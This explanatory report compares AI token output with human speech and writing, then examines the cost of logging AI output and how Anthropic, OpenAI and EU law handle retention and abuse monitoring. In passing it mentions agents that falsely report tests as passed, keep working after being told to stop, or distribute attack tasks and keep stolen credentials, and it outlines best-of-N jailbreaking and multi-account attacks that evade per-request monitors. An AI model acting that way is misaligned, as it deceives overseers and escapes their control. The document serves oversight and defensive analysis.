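Output varies by a factor of 40 between the top and bottom rows, but the number of tokens processed varies by less than a factor of 3. The chips do a broadly similar amount of work in each case, and more of that work goes to processing input when prompts are long. Most of the spread in Epoch AI's estimate therefore comes from uncertainty about the share of tokens that are output, which also makes it hard to convert the companies' totals into amounts of newly generated text.

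The bottom row is probably too low for coding agents. Epoch AI's model treats every request as a single turn, so the chips process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. In practice, nearly all of an agent's input comes from the cache, which removes most of the computation needed to process it, although the chips still have to load the stored results as they generate text.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high or too low for every size of request. Epoch AI leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI computing power, so the estimate is too low as a world total. It also assumes that the chips only answer requests, although companies use many of them to train models and demand falls at night. Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the best closed models of spring 2026, which would generate fewer tokens on the same chips, and larger than the cheap models that handle much of the everyday traffic.

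Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. At that rate, capacity would be between about 1.7 billion and 68 billion output tokens a second by the end of 2026.

### Demand for tokens

Epoch AI estimates that if all the world's software engineers worked the way a few heavy-using companies do, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, or roughly 17 to 350 trillion a day. Its summary refers to these only as "tokens".

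Epoch AI's low estimate is about 1 million output tokens per person per day. It is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and assumes 25 input tokens for every output token. The high estimate is based on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI applies these amounts to the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily, 47% of the 30 million worldwide.

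The Apple figure is a spending limit, so actual use may be much lower. The Meta figure depends heavily on the assumed ratio, which implies that output makes up 3.8% of tokens. *TraceLab* measured a share of 0.34% among developers using coding agents. At that share, each Meta employee would account for about 80,000 output tokens a day, and the low end of the world estimate would fall from 200 million tokens a second to about 13 million.

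Epoch AI also estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply, and concludes that a shortage of computing power is likely. It bases its demand estimate on the rise in tokens processed at Google and across the industry. Google's total grew somewhat more slowly than tenfold, rising 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. Output has probably grown more slowly still, because its share of processed tokens has been falling. If processed tokens grew tenfold while that share fell from 9% to 6%, as it did on OpenRouter over nearly two years, output would grow about sevenfold. A shortage could still follow, since long prompts use computing power even when the answers are short.

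### Comparing the two estimates

The two methods' estimates overlap only when they use different output shares for the same traffic. The combined total of 8 quadrillion tokens processed a month implies between 155 and 775 million output tokens a second, and the chips could generate at least 500 million. In the overlap, between 500 and 775 million, the traffic estimate requires an output share of at least 16%, while the hardware estimate uses 0.8%.

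Comparing tokens processed avoids this problem. The combined total is about 3.1 billion tokens a second, whereas the chips Epoch AI counted could process between 65 and 180 billion. The reported traffic would use 2% to 5% of that capacity, or 4% to 11% with the higher count for China. The published totals are therefore physically plausible, but they are so far below capacity that this comparison can't show which Chinese count is right or how much of the traffic is new text.

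Epoch AI's own estimate of Google's output depends heavily on how many input and output tokens it assumes per request. Epoch AI treats Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second as requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which gives 130 million output tokens a second, or about 340 trillion a month. It bases this request size partly on the OpenRouter study, citing an average response of about 800 tokens, but the study's figure is 400. With 500 output tokens per request instead of 1,000, Google's output would be about 70 million tokens a second, or 180 trillion a month, close to the bottom of the range in the earlier table.

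Google could show how much of its own reported volume is newly generated by publishing monthly output tokens next to the total. Its usage records already count output tokens separately, and DeepSeek has published the split for a single day without exposing what any user wrote. OpenAI evidently totals output tokens too, since it has published Codex's share of the output tokens its own staff use.

Separate figures for consumer apps, APIs and coding agents would help more than a single company-wide share of newly generated text, because that share can change when usage shifts between products, even if each product works as before. Counts of cached tokens would show how much of the input is re-read, and counts of reasoning tokens would show how much of the new text users never see.

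## How AI output compares with human speech and writing

If output made up 5% to 10% of the token totals that Google, OpenAI and China reported in spring 2026, the AI systems covered by those totals were generating 400 to 800 trillion tokens a month. That is much less than all the people in the world say in a month, but probably several times as much as they write.

### How much people say

The best-known estimate of how much people speak is about 16,000 words per person per day. It comes from *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (Mehl, Vazire and colleagues, 2007), a study of 396 university students in the United States and Mexico. The students wore voice recorders for two to ten days. Each recorder switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and the wearer couldn't tell when. The researchers counted the words the wearer spoke in these recordings, which covered 4% of the waking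 day, and scaled the count up to the whole waking day. Women averaged 16,215 words and men 15,669, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A much larger replication, *Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025), lowered the figure to an average of 12,792 words a day. It pooled 631,030 recordings of 2,197 people aged 10 to 94. Individuals ranged from 62 to 124,134 words a day. People aged 25 to 64 spoke about 17,000 words a day, while teenagers and people over 65 spoke around 9,000.

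Neither study represents the world's population well. The replication drew its participants from the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia, which together have less than 5% of the world's people, and it included no children under 10. It also captured little conversation at work, because ethical and legal rules limit recording there. Its totals may therefore be too low for a teacher and too high for someone who works in silence.

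The average may also be out of date. Tidwell and colleagues found that the number of words people spoke a day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2018. In an interview with Rajalakshmi (2026), *Are we talking less?*, Mehl attributes the decline partly to phones and partly to the loss of small exchanges with cashiers, neighbours and strangers. There are no data after 2019, but if the decline had continued at the same rate, the average would now be about 10,300 words a day.

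Thompson combines the replication's result, rounded to 13,000 spoken words, with an assumed 3,000 written words. The human total is then

16,000 words × 1.33 tokens per word × 8.3 billion people ≈ 177 trillion tokens a day,

or 5.3 quadrillion a month. Speech accounts for 4.3 quadrillion of this, or 3.4 quadrillion if people now speak only 10,300 words a day.

Other estimates of the human total are similar. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts all human communication at about 150 trillion tokens a day. A chart in Thompson (2026), *Output per frontier AI model*, uses a round 20,000 words per person, which gives 213 trillion tokens a day.

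### How much people write

The figure for writing is much weaker. Thompson cites no study for the 3,000 written words a day, which come to about 1 quadrillion tokens a month across the world's population. People who type on a phone with two thumbs average 38 words a minute, according to Aalto University's *Smartphone typing speeds catching up with keyboards*, so 3,000 words would take them about 80 minutes. The figure assumes that the average person writes that much every day, counting infants and people who can't read.

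Researchers who logged phone typing found far fewer words. For *Putting Language into Context Using Smartphone-Based Keyboard Logging* (2024), Bemmann, Koch and colleagues used an app that logged typing in every other app on the Android phones of 624 adults in Germany for up to six months in 2020. Participants averaged 146 words a day. In a smaller study, *A Need-finding Study for Understanding Text Entry in Smartphone App Usage* (2021), 17 people typed 71,974 words in about two weeks, or roughly 300 words each per day. Neither log includes typing on computers, where many office workers do most of their writing.

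Message and email traffic offers a check that does include computers. Educating Silicon estimates that people write about 0.6 trillion words a day in instant messages. It starts from about 200 billion messages a day across the largest services and halves this to 100 billion messages sent, because companies probably count a group message once for each recipient. It then multiplies by 5.85 words, the average length in a study of WhatsApp messages.

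The email estimate starts with 350 billion emails a day and excludes all but 45 billion as spam. Removing three quarters of the remaining 45 billion as copies to several recipients leaves about 11 billion distinct emails. At an assumed 50 words each, they add roughly 0.5 trillion words a day.

Messages and email together come to 1.1 trillion words a day worldwide, or 44 trillion tokens a month. That is about 130 words a day per person, close to the figure from the German phone log. Even if only half of all email is spam and the message count contains no duplicates, the total rises to only 134 trillion tokens a month. Social media adds little, since Facebook's 3 billion users write about 0.05 trillion words a day at the posting rate Educating Silicon assumes.

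These estimates omit reports, schoolwork, computer code and handwriting, for which there seem to be no good worldwide figures. If we allow for them, a reasonable range for human writing is 50 to 200 trillion tokens a month, or 150 to 600 words per person per day. Thompson's figure of 3,000 words is probably at least five times too high.

### Whether AI has overtaken people

The table compares the human estimates with AI output at shares of 5% and 25%, the range used for the published totals.

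| Source of the text | Trillion tokens a month |
|---|---|
| Human speech, 13,000 words per person per day | 4,300 |
| Human writing, 3,000 words per person per day | 1,000 |
| Human writing, 150 to 600 words per person per day | 50 to 200 |
| AI output: Google, OpenAI's APIs and China's lower count | 400 to 2,000 |
| AI output: Google and China's higher count | 900 to 4,600 |

People supposedly say and write 5.3 quadrillion tokens each month. AI output would match that if it made up 66% of the 8 quadrillion tokens processed under the lower Chinese count, or 29% of the 18.2 quadrillion that Google and China alone processed under the higher count. In the two largest traffic samples, output made up 6% to 7% of tokens.

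The totals leave out ChatGPT and Claude, but adding them would close the gap with human output only under extreme assumptions. Even with the higher Chinese count and a 25% output share, the AI total would be about 0.7 quadrillion tokens below the human total. That shortfall is more than twice what Thompson estimates OpenAI was generating each month in late 2025.

Leaving out speech reverses the result. If people write 200 trillion tokens a month, AI systems write more than people if their output share is above 2.5%, even with the lower Chinese count. AI systems therefore probably already write more than people do. With Thompson's figure of 3,000 words, the threshold would be 12.5%, and people would probably still write more than AI systems on the lower Chinese count.

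Whether to include human speech depends on the purpose of the comparison. Writing is the closer match for estimating how much text exists to store or read. But chatbot replies often take the place of conversation, so a comparison of who influences people's opinions should include speech.

The comparison is also uneven because the AI total includes reasoning tokens, while Thompson's human total excludes thought. Reasoning made up 41% of output in *TraceLab*'s Codex sessions. Removing that share from all AI output would leave 240 to 470 trillion tokens a month, still above the likely range for human writing.

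### Altman's comparison and Thompson's forecast

In February 2024, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI generated about 100 billion words a day, a thousandth of the roughly 100 trillion generated by all people on earth, in a post quoted by the newsletter Interconnects (2025). His figure for people is credible, since it equals about 12,000 words per person a day, close to the spoken average that Tidwell and colleagues later reported. OpenAI published no token counts at the time that could confirm its own figure, but 100 billion words a day implies 4 trillion output tokens a month, which is plausible given that Google was processing 9.7 trillion.

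Thompson also quotes a remark from December 2025 that an AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day. This would be 75 times Altman's figure for OpenAI, but about 6% of the human total. The speaker expected a single company's models to produce more tokens than all of humanity, then ten times as many, then a hundred times as many.

Thompson put dates on such forecasts in February 2026. He projected that all AI models combined would pass humanity's output by June 2026, and that a single company would do so by January 2027. The projection assumes that AI output grows tenfold a year and reaches 600 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2026, which implies about 60 trillion a day at the end of 2025. Steady growth at that rate gives 190 trillion a day by the end of June 2026, just above the human total.

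The crossover forecast for June almost certainly didn't happen. For companies that report only a total, the forecast uses Thompson's estimate that output makes up 25% of it. Using 6.5% instead cuts those companies' estimated output to about a quarter, and at tenfold growth a year, it takes seven months to make up a fourfold shortfall. The forecast's growth rate was also too high for Google.

Thompson's list of later news includes 107 trillion tokens a day for Google and 140 trillion for China. These figures count all tokens processed, not only output, so their total of 247 trillion does not confirm the forecast. If output is 5% of the tokens processed, the total implies about 12 trillion output tokens a day. If it is 25%, the total implies about 62 trillion.

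The forecast for a single company looks even less likely to come true. Google processed 107 trillion tokens a day in May, which would have been less than the human total even if it had generated every one of those tokens.

AI output could plausibly pass human speech and writing combined at a later date. Suppose AI systems generated 400 to 800 trillion tokens a month in spring 2026. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, and Google's total grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. If AI output grows at a rate between those two, it would pass the combined human total of 5.3 quadrillion tokens a month between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Starting from the higher Chinese count, it would do so between the end of 2026 and late 2027.

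### How much of the web AI has written

Most AI output never reaches the public. Chatbot answers go to one person, usually nobody reads reasoning tokens, and much of an agent's output consists of commands to other programs. Studies of published web pages therefore miss most AI output, though claims that AI has "taken over" writing often rest on them.

In the broadest of these studies, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in all languages and from 2019 to August 2026. They ran detection software on each page and corrected the results for its errors. They used pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare, to estimate how often the software wrongly flagged human writing, and texts of known origin to estimate how much AI writing it missed. After these corrections, about 24%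 of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most connected group. The two least connected groups accounted for about four fifths of the growth.

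The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, published a much lower figure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but reported the share of pages the detector flagged, without correcting for AI text it missed. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of languages doesn't explain the lower figure, because AI text is more common in English than in other languages.

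Pages written before ChatGPT's release lower both figures. The Pew analysis found signs of AI in 35% of pages dated after the release. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, so this group may not be typical. Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive and found the same percentage for newly published websites in mid-2025, according to FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026).

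The AI-generated share is even higher among articles. Graphite, a search-marketing company, ran three detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Graphite counted an article as AI-generated only if AI had written or assisted with most of the text. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% in the second year, then stayed near 50% from about January 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026).

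AI text can level off among new articles while growing faster across the web. It may now be spreading mainly to other kinds of page, such as business sites and product descriptions, or into pages that people revise.

Readers see less AI text than these shares suggest. Graphite's earlier study, covered in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, found that people wrote 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 82% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. The same article cites a 2022 Europol report that expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026. All later measurements are far below that.

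Published pages are a tiny part of what AI generates. Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, according to Axios. Even if each had 1,000 tokens and AI had written half of them, they would contain at most 2.5 trillion AI tokens, less than 1% of the estimated monthly output. The archive misses social media and pages behind logins, but including them would probably not change this conclusion. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that the indexed web holds about 400 trillion tokens of usable text, and AI systems now generate at least that much every month. Outsiders who study the web see very little of what the models write, and only text that someone chose to publish.

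### Unmonitored human talk

Nobody monitors most of what people say, and few would want anyone to. If society can live with more than 4 quadrillion tokens of unmonitored speech a month, it is not in itself alarming that nobody reads most AI output. Institutions mostly check what people do, through controls on things like payments, prescriptions and building work, and rely on listeners to report dangerous talk.

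This argument works fairly well for a chatbot explaining a recipe. It is weaker for agents, because some of their output consists of commands that a program carries out immediately, with no listener who might object. The human precedent suggests checking those commands first, which are only part of the text.

AI output is also much easier to record than speech. Hundreds of research assistants spent tens of thousands of hours transcribing the roughly 6,000 hours of audio snippets that Tidwell and colleagues used. AI output is already digital text, and most of it passes through the servers of a few companies. Those companies could store and search it without recording anyone's voice, although chatbot conversations can be as private as spoken ones. No central company handles the text from models that people run on their own machines.

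Human speech is spread across billions of people, each of whom can physically say only so much in a day. The most talkative participant in the replication spoke about 124,000 words in a day. One person running ten coding agents around the clock could generate about 4.5 million words a day, or 36 times as many.

Those agents may also all be copies of one model, in which case they share its faults. A model that answered a billion requests a day and gave dangerous advice in one response out of a million would give dangerous advice a thousand times a day, each time from the same cause. People also repeat one another's mistakes, but those mistakes have to spread from person to person, while a faulty update can reach all of a model's users on the same day.

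Shared faults also make some oversight easier. A fault that testers find in one copy of a model is present in every other copy, and the company can correct them all together, whereas listening to one person reveals little about what a stranger will say. But the testers have to trigger the fault first, and one that appears only in rare circumstances may not show up until millions of people are using the model.

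## Logging AI output: storage costs and limits on keeping records

Storing everything that AI systems read and write costs very little compared with running them. One quadrillion tokens at 4 bytes each take up 4 million gigabytes. Cloud companies typically charge about $0.02 per gigabyte a month for standard storage, so storing those tokens would cost about $80,000 a month. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At that price, a quadrillion input tokens would cost $10 billion, about 125,000 times as much as storing them for a month.

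Cached input sells for far less, but even at Anthropic's price of $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2, a quadrillion tokens would bring in $200 million, 2,500 times the storage bill.

The storage bill also depends on how long a company keeps its records. With 30-day retention it holds about one month of traffic at a time, and with one-year retention it holds twelve. The table shows the monthly cost once records have accumulated for the full retention period, assuming steady traffic and no compression.

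| Tokens processed a month | 30 days | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quadrillion | $80,000 | $480,000 | $960,000 |
| 3.2 quadrillion (Google, May 2026) | $256,000 | $1.5 million | $3.1 million |
| 8 quadrillion (Google, OpenAI's APIs and China's lower count) | $640,000 | $3.8 million | $7.7 million |

AI companies could afford to store logs of years of text. Having a model read those logs costs far more than storing them.

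### Removing repeats and compressing

The table counts every re-read as new text, but a log needs to store each passage only once. The logging program can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the content of each passage. When the same passage appears in the next request, the program records the code instead of the text. The entry for step 12 of an agent's run then contains only a reference to the history up to step 11 and the new text.

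The twenty-step agent described earlier processed 332,000 tokens, but its transcript has 28,000, so removing repeated text makes the log about 12 times smaller. With forty steps, it would be about 22 times smaller. The median step in *TraceLab*'s coding sessions re-read about 119,000 tokens and added about 1,100, which suggests that removing repeats would make those logs roughly 110 times smaller.

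General-purpose compression then cuts English text to about a third of its size. If a quadrillion processed tokens came entirely from runs like the twenty-step example, the log would be about 340 terabytes without repeats and 110 after compression, which would cost about $2,200 a month to store. Storing token numbers instead of letters also saves space. With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, each token needs 18 bits, or 2.25 bytes, instead of 4 bytes for its letters, but the company has to keep the matching tokenizer for as long as it keeps the log.

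Reported totals can grow much faster than the logs because they count repeated text each time it is read. Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% with Fable 5.1, according to Axios. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that this saves customers about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on work by agents. Cheaper re-reading encourages long sessions, which widen the gap between the totals and the logs.

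When an agent compacts a conversation, it replaces earlier text with a summary. A log that keeps only the latest version loses whatever the summary left out, so the logging program has to save the original text as well.

### Files, images and indexes

The figure of 4 bytes per token holds only for text. Google counts a second of audio as 32 tokens, which would take 128 bytes at that rate, but speech compressed to 32 kilobits a second takes 4,000 bytes. A second of video at 300 tokens would take 1,200 bytes, but a recording at 2 megabits a second takes about 250,000. If 1% of a quadrillion tokens came from new video of this kind, the recordings would fill 8.3 petabytes, about twice as much as the whole log in the first calculation. A company can save space by keeping only a hash of each file, but then nobody can view the picture or play the recording later.

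Tool calls can also make the token count understate the size of a complete record, because agent programs often shorten a long result before passing it to the model. A test might produce 50 megabytes of messages, of which the model receives the last few thousand characters. The token count covers only those characters, but a complete record would include all 50 megabytes.

Searching the log requires an index, which can be larger than the text. One common method splits the text into passages and stores a list of numbers representing the meaning of each. If each passage is 500 tokens (2,000 bytes) and each list has 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes, the index takes up 4,000 bytes per passage. The log and index together are then three times the size of the log alone.

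Cloud companies also charge for each write, often about $0.005 per thousand writes. The average request in the Chutes records had about 6,300 tokens, so a quadrillion tokens would be about 160 billion requests. Saving each request as a separate file would cost about $800,000, ten times the monthly storage bill. Putting a thousand requests in each file would reduce this to about $800.

### A usable record of an agent's work

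The saved text of a chatbot conversation is a mostly complete record of it. An agent also changes things outside the conversation, so an investigator needs more than its messages to know what it did.

| Part of the record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Account, access key, and the person or program behind the request | Who started the work, and whether someone may have used a stolen key |
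| Model version, settings, standing instructions and tool descriptions | Which system acted and what its operator had told it to do |
| Everything the model received at each step | What the model had read before it acted, including any malicious instructions hidden in a web page |
| Output, including reasoning tokens | What the model wrote and which plan it stated |
| Tool calls with their exact settings, results and errors | Which actions the program attempted and which succeeded |
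| Copies or hashes of files before and after each change | What the action altered |
| Times, and identifiers that link steps, sessions and helper agents | The order of events and which agent gave work to which |
| Permissions and human approvals | Whether the agent had authority to act |
| Alerts from monitors and the response to them | Whether anyone noticed, and how quickly |

Suppose an agent runs a script called "cleanup", and the transcript shows the command and the word "done" but doesn't list the files the script deleted. If someone has edited the script since, reading the current version won't show what the agent ran. The investigator needs the script as it was when the agent ran it, along with a list of the files before and after. Web pages and databases can change in the same way.

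Running the agent again won't necessarily reproduce what happened. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions, and the company may have retired the model by then. The agent's own summary isn't enough either, because an agent can report that a test passed without having run it.

When an AI agent works for a customer, the provider and the customer see different parts of the work. The text passes through the provider's servers, but the commands often run on the customer's machines. The provider sees only the results that the agent's program sends back, while the customer's system logs may show that a file changed but not why.

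Serious misuse can be spread across many records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A complete transcript of any one session would have shown only part of the attack.

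### How long companies keep prompts and outputs

Companies usually delete business customers' text within weeks. OpenAI normally keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026), which summarises the company's documentation. It can also approve customers for zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or outputs after processing a request. Some API features don't support this, and OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models.

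The table lists the main retention periods. The entries for Google, ChatGPT and Claude's consumer plans follow the terms the companies published in 2025.

| Service | Usual retention |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API with zero data retention | None after processing, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse images |
| ChatGPT consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
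| Google's Gemini app | 18 months by default, or 3 or 36 months if the user chooses |
| Google's Gemini API, paid use | 55 days |
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, or up to five years if the user allows training |
| Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, business use | At least 30 days by default |

Companies keep some text longer if it has been flagged or reviewed. Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini app let it keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

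With a 30-day limit, the text of an unflagged incident is deleted before most investigations could begin. For example, a customer who discovers in March that an agent altered records in December has to rely on logs the customer kept.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and data extortion campaigns can also consist of requests that look harmless individually.

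The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to turn retention on before they could use the new models. It made no difference to consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept, or to users of less capable models. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

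*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. For banks and other regulated firms, treating Anthropic as another company that held their sensitive data meant notifying customers and rewriting contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

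In a risk report in August, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but called it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted the passage a week later, when OpenAI announced that it wouldn't adopt such a rule.

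### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on August 19, 2026, OpenAI promised eligible customers that zero data retention would remain available for its most capable models. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some risks show up only when several interactions are viewed together, and its existing safety systems for these customers examined each one separately. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another.

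OpenAI's answer, Private Safety Processing, works in five steps:

1. A customer's program sends a request, and OpenAI's existing automated systems check that single interaction.
2. The prompt and response go into storage on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
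3. Automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that keeps working after someone has told it to stop.
4. If the systems find a likely problem, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of activity and its severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may choose to share some of them, for example to appeal.

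Under this system, someone still keeps the text after OpenAI has processed the request. "Zero data retention" means that OpenAI keeps nothing in a form its staff can read. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) and argues that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping some representation of the past. Gogia also argues that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating incidents to the customer, and that Private Safety Processing doesn't provide a forensic record.

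The promise that no employee can see the text also doesn't cover OpenAI's software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. The one exception for human review is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under zero data retention, because US law requires it to report such material.

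OpenAI's announcement didn't specify how long customers must keep the text, how often the software scans it or what triggers an alert. The company promised a technical white paper for September, and the rollout began that month, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. That article and other press accounts from late November describe the system without citing a white paper, so outsiders still appear to depend on OpenAI's description.

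### Processing text that the provider can't see

On November 25, OpenAI announced that it had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. This arrangement is stricter than Private Safety Processing, which limits what OpenAI's staff can see in stored text. Private Inference is meant to keep the text hidden from OpenAI while the model is working on it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

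The method, called confidential computing, runs the model in an isolated part of the hardware and keeps prompts and responses encrypted outside it. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it is running. The customer's software sends data only if the attestation matches an approved version. OpenAI hasn't given a date for general release.

A safety monitor can work under this arrangement if it runs inside the same isolated environment and sends out only a signal. Customers would then have to trust the monitor as well. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that such systems give weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption, because users still depend on the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure,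 lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are difficult because an attestation covers only one version of the software, and safety teams need to change their monitors when attackers change their methods.

### Anthropic moves the records to its customers

Anthropic softened its rule on September 1 by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It also offered eligible customers zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. An early version opened to customers on November 23.

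Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the 30-day requirement remains, but customers can now store the text in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored text for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer that contains no prompts or responses. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the related data. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays within the provider's environment, according to Help Net Security.

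| | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI, Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the text | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers under the customer's keys |
| Required retention | 30 days | Not stated in the announcement |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case | The full alert |
| What the AI company receives | An alert, without access to the text | Category and severity |
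| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta | Rollout began in September |

Anthropic and OpenAI started from opposite positions but arrived at similar designs, and they now differ mainly in how openly they describe the retention. Anthropic requires customers to keep the text for 30 days, while OpenAI calls its arrangement zero data retention even though it relies on text that customers keep.

Customers pay for the storage. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the company expects the fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage. The fees would be small for the Pegatron developer described earlier, who processed 15.3 billion tokens in four weeks. Storing all of those tokens, including repeats, would take 61 gigabytes and cost about $1.20 a month, while the tokens themselves would cost roughly $4,700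 at Fable 5.2's prices. Cloud companies also charge for reading and transferring data, so frequent scans of the whole 30 days could cost more than the storage.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic defends keeping data "for a meaningful period of time". The company hasn't argued that 30 days is the right period, and it didn't say in September how far back its scans go. An attacker who spreads requests over several months might leave too little in any 30-day period for the software to recognise. Storage costs don't prevent a longer window, so the limit must come from privacy concerns, what customers will accept, or the cost of analysing the text.

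Leaving the records with the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's access key, because the customer is the victim and has every reason to investigate. It does need staff to handle the alerts, however. The arrangement is weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model. The suspect then controls the evidence, and the AI company has only a short label to go on when deciding whether to close the account. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company still applies its real-time safety checks to all traffic, including traffic under zero data retention.

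Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to compare data across accounts, but the new system stores each customer's text separately. The company could still compare alerts, but it would have more trouble spotting an attack spread across several customers' accounts if no single customer's records looked suspicious enough to trigger an alert.

### The EU's logging duties

The 2026 dispute was about what records companies choose to keep. The European Union's AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices.

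Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

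The Act is fairly vague about what a log must contain. Article 12 gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, "events" needn't mean every prompt and output, so a company might meet the duty by logging only decisions, errors and human interventions, which take up far less space than the full text.

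Six months is also much longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI normally keeps API logs, so a firm that builds a hiring tool on a model's API would need to keep its own records. An AI company that keeps no logs has none under its control, so in practice the duty falls on the firms that build and use the tool.

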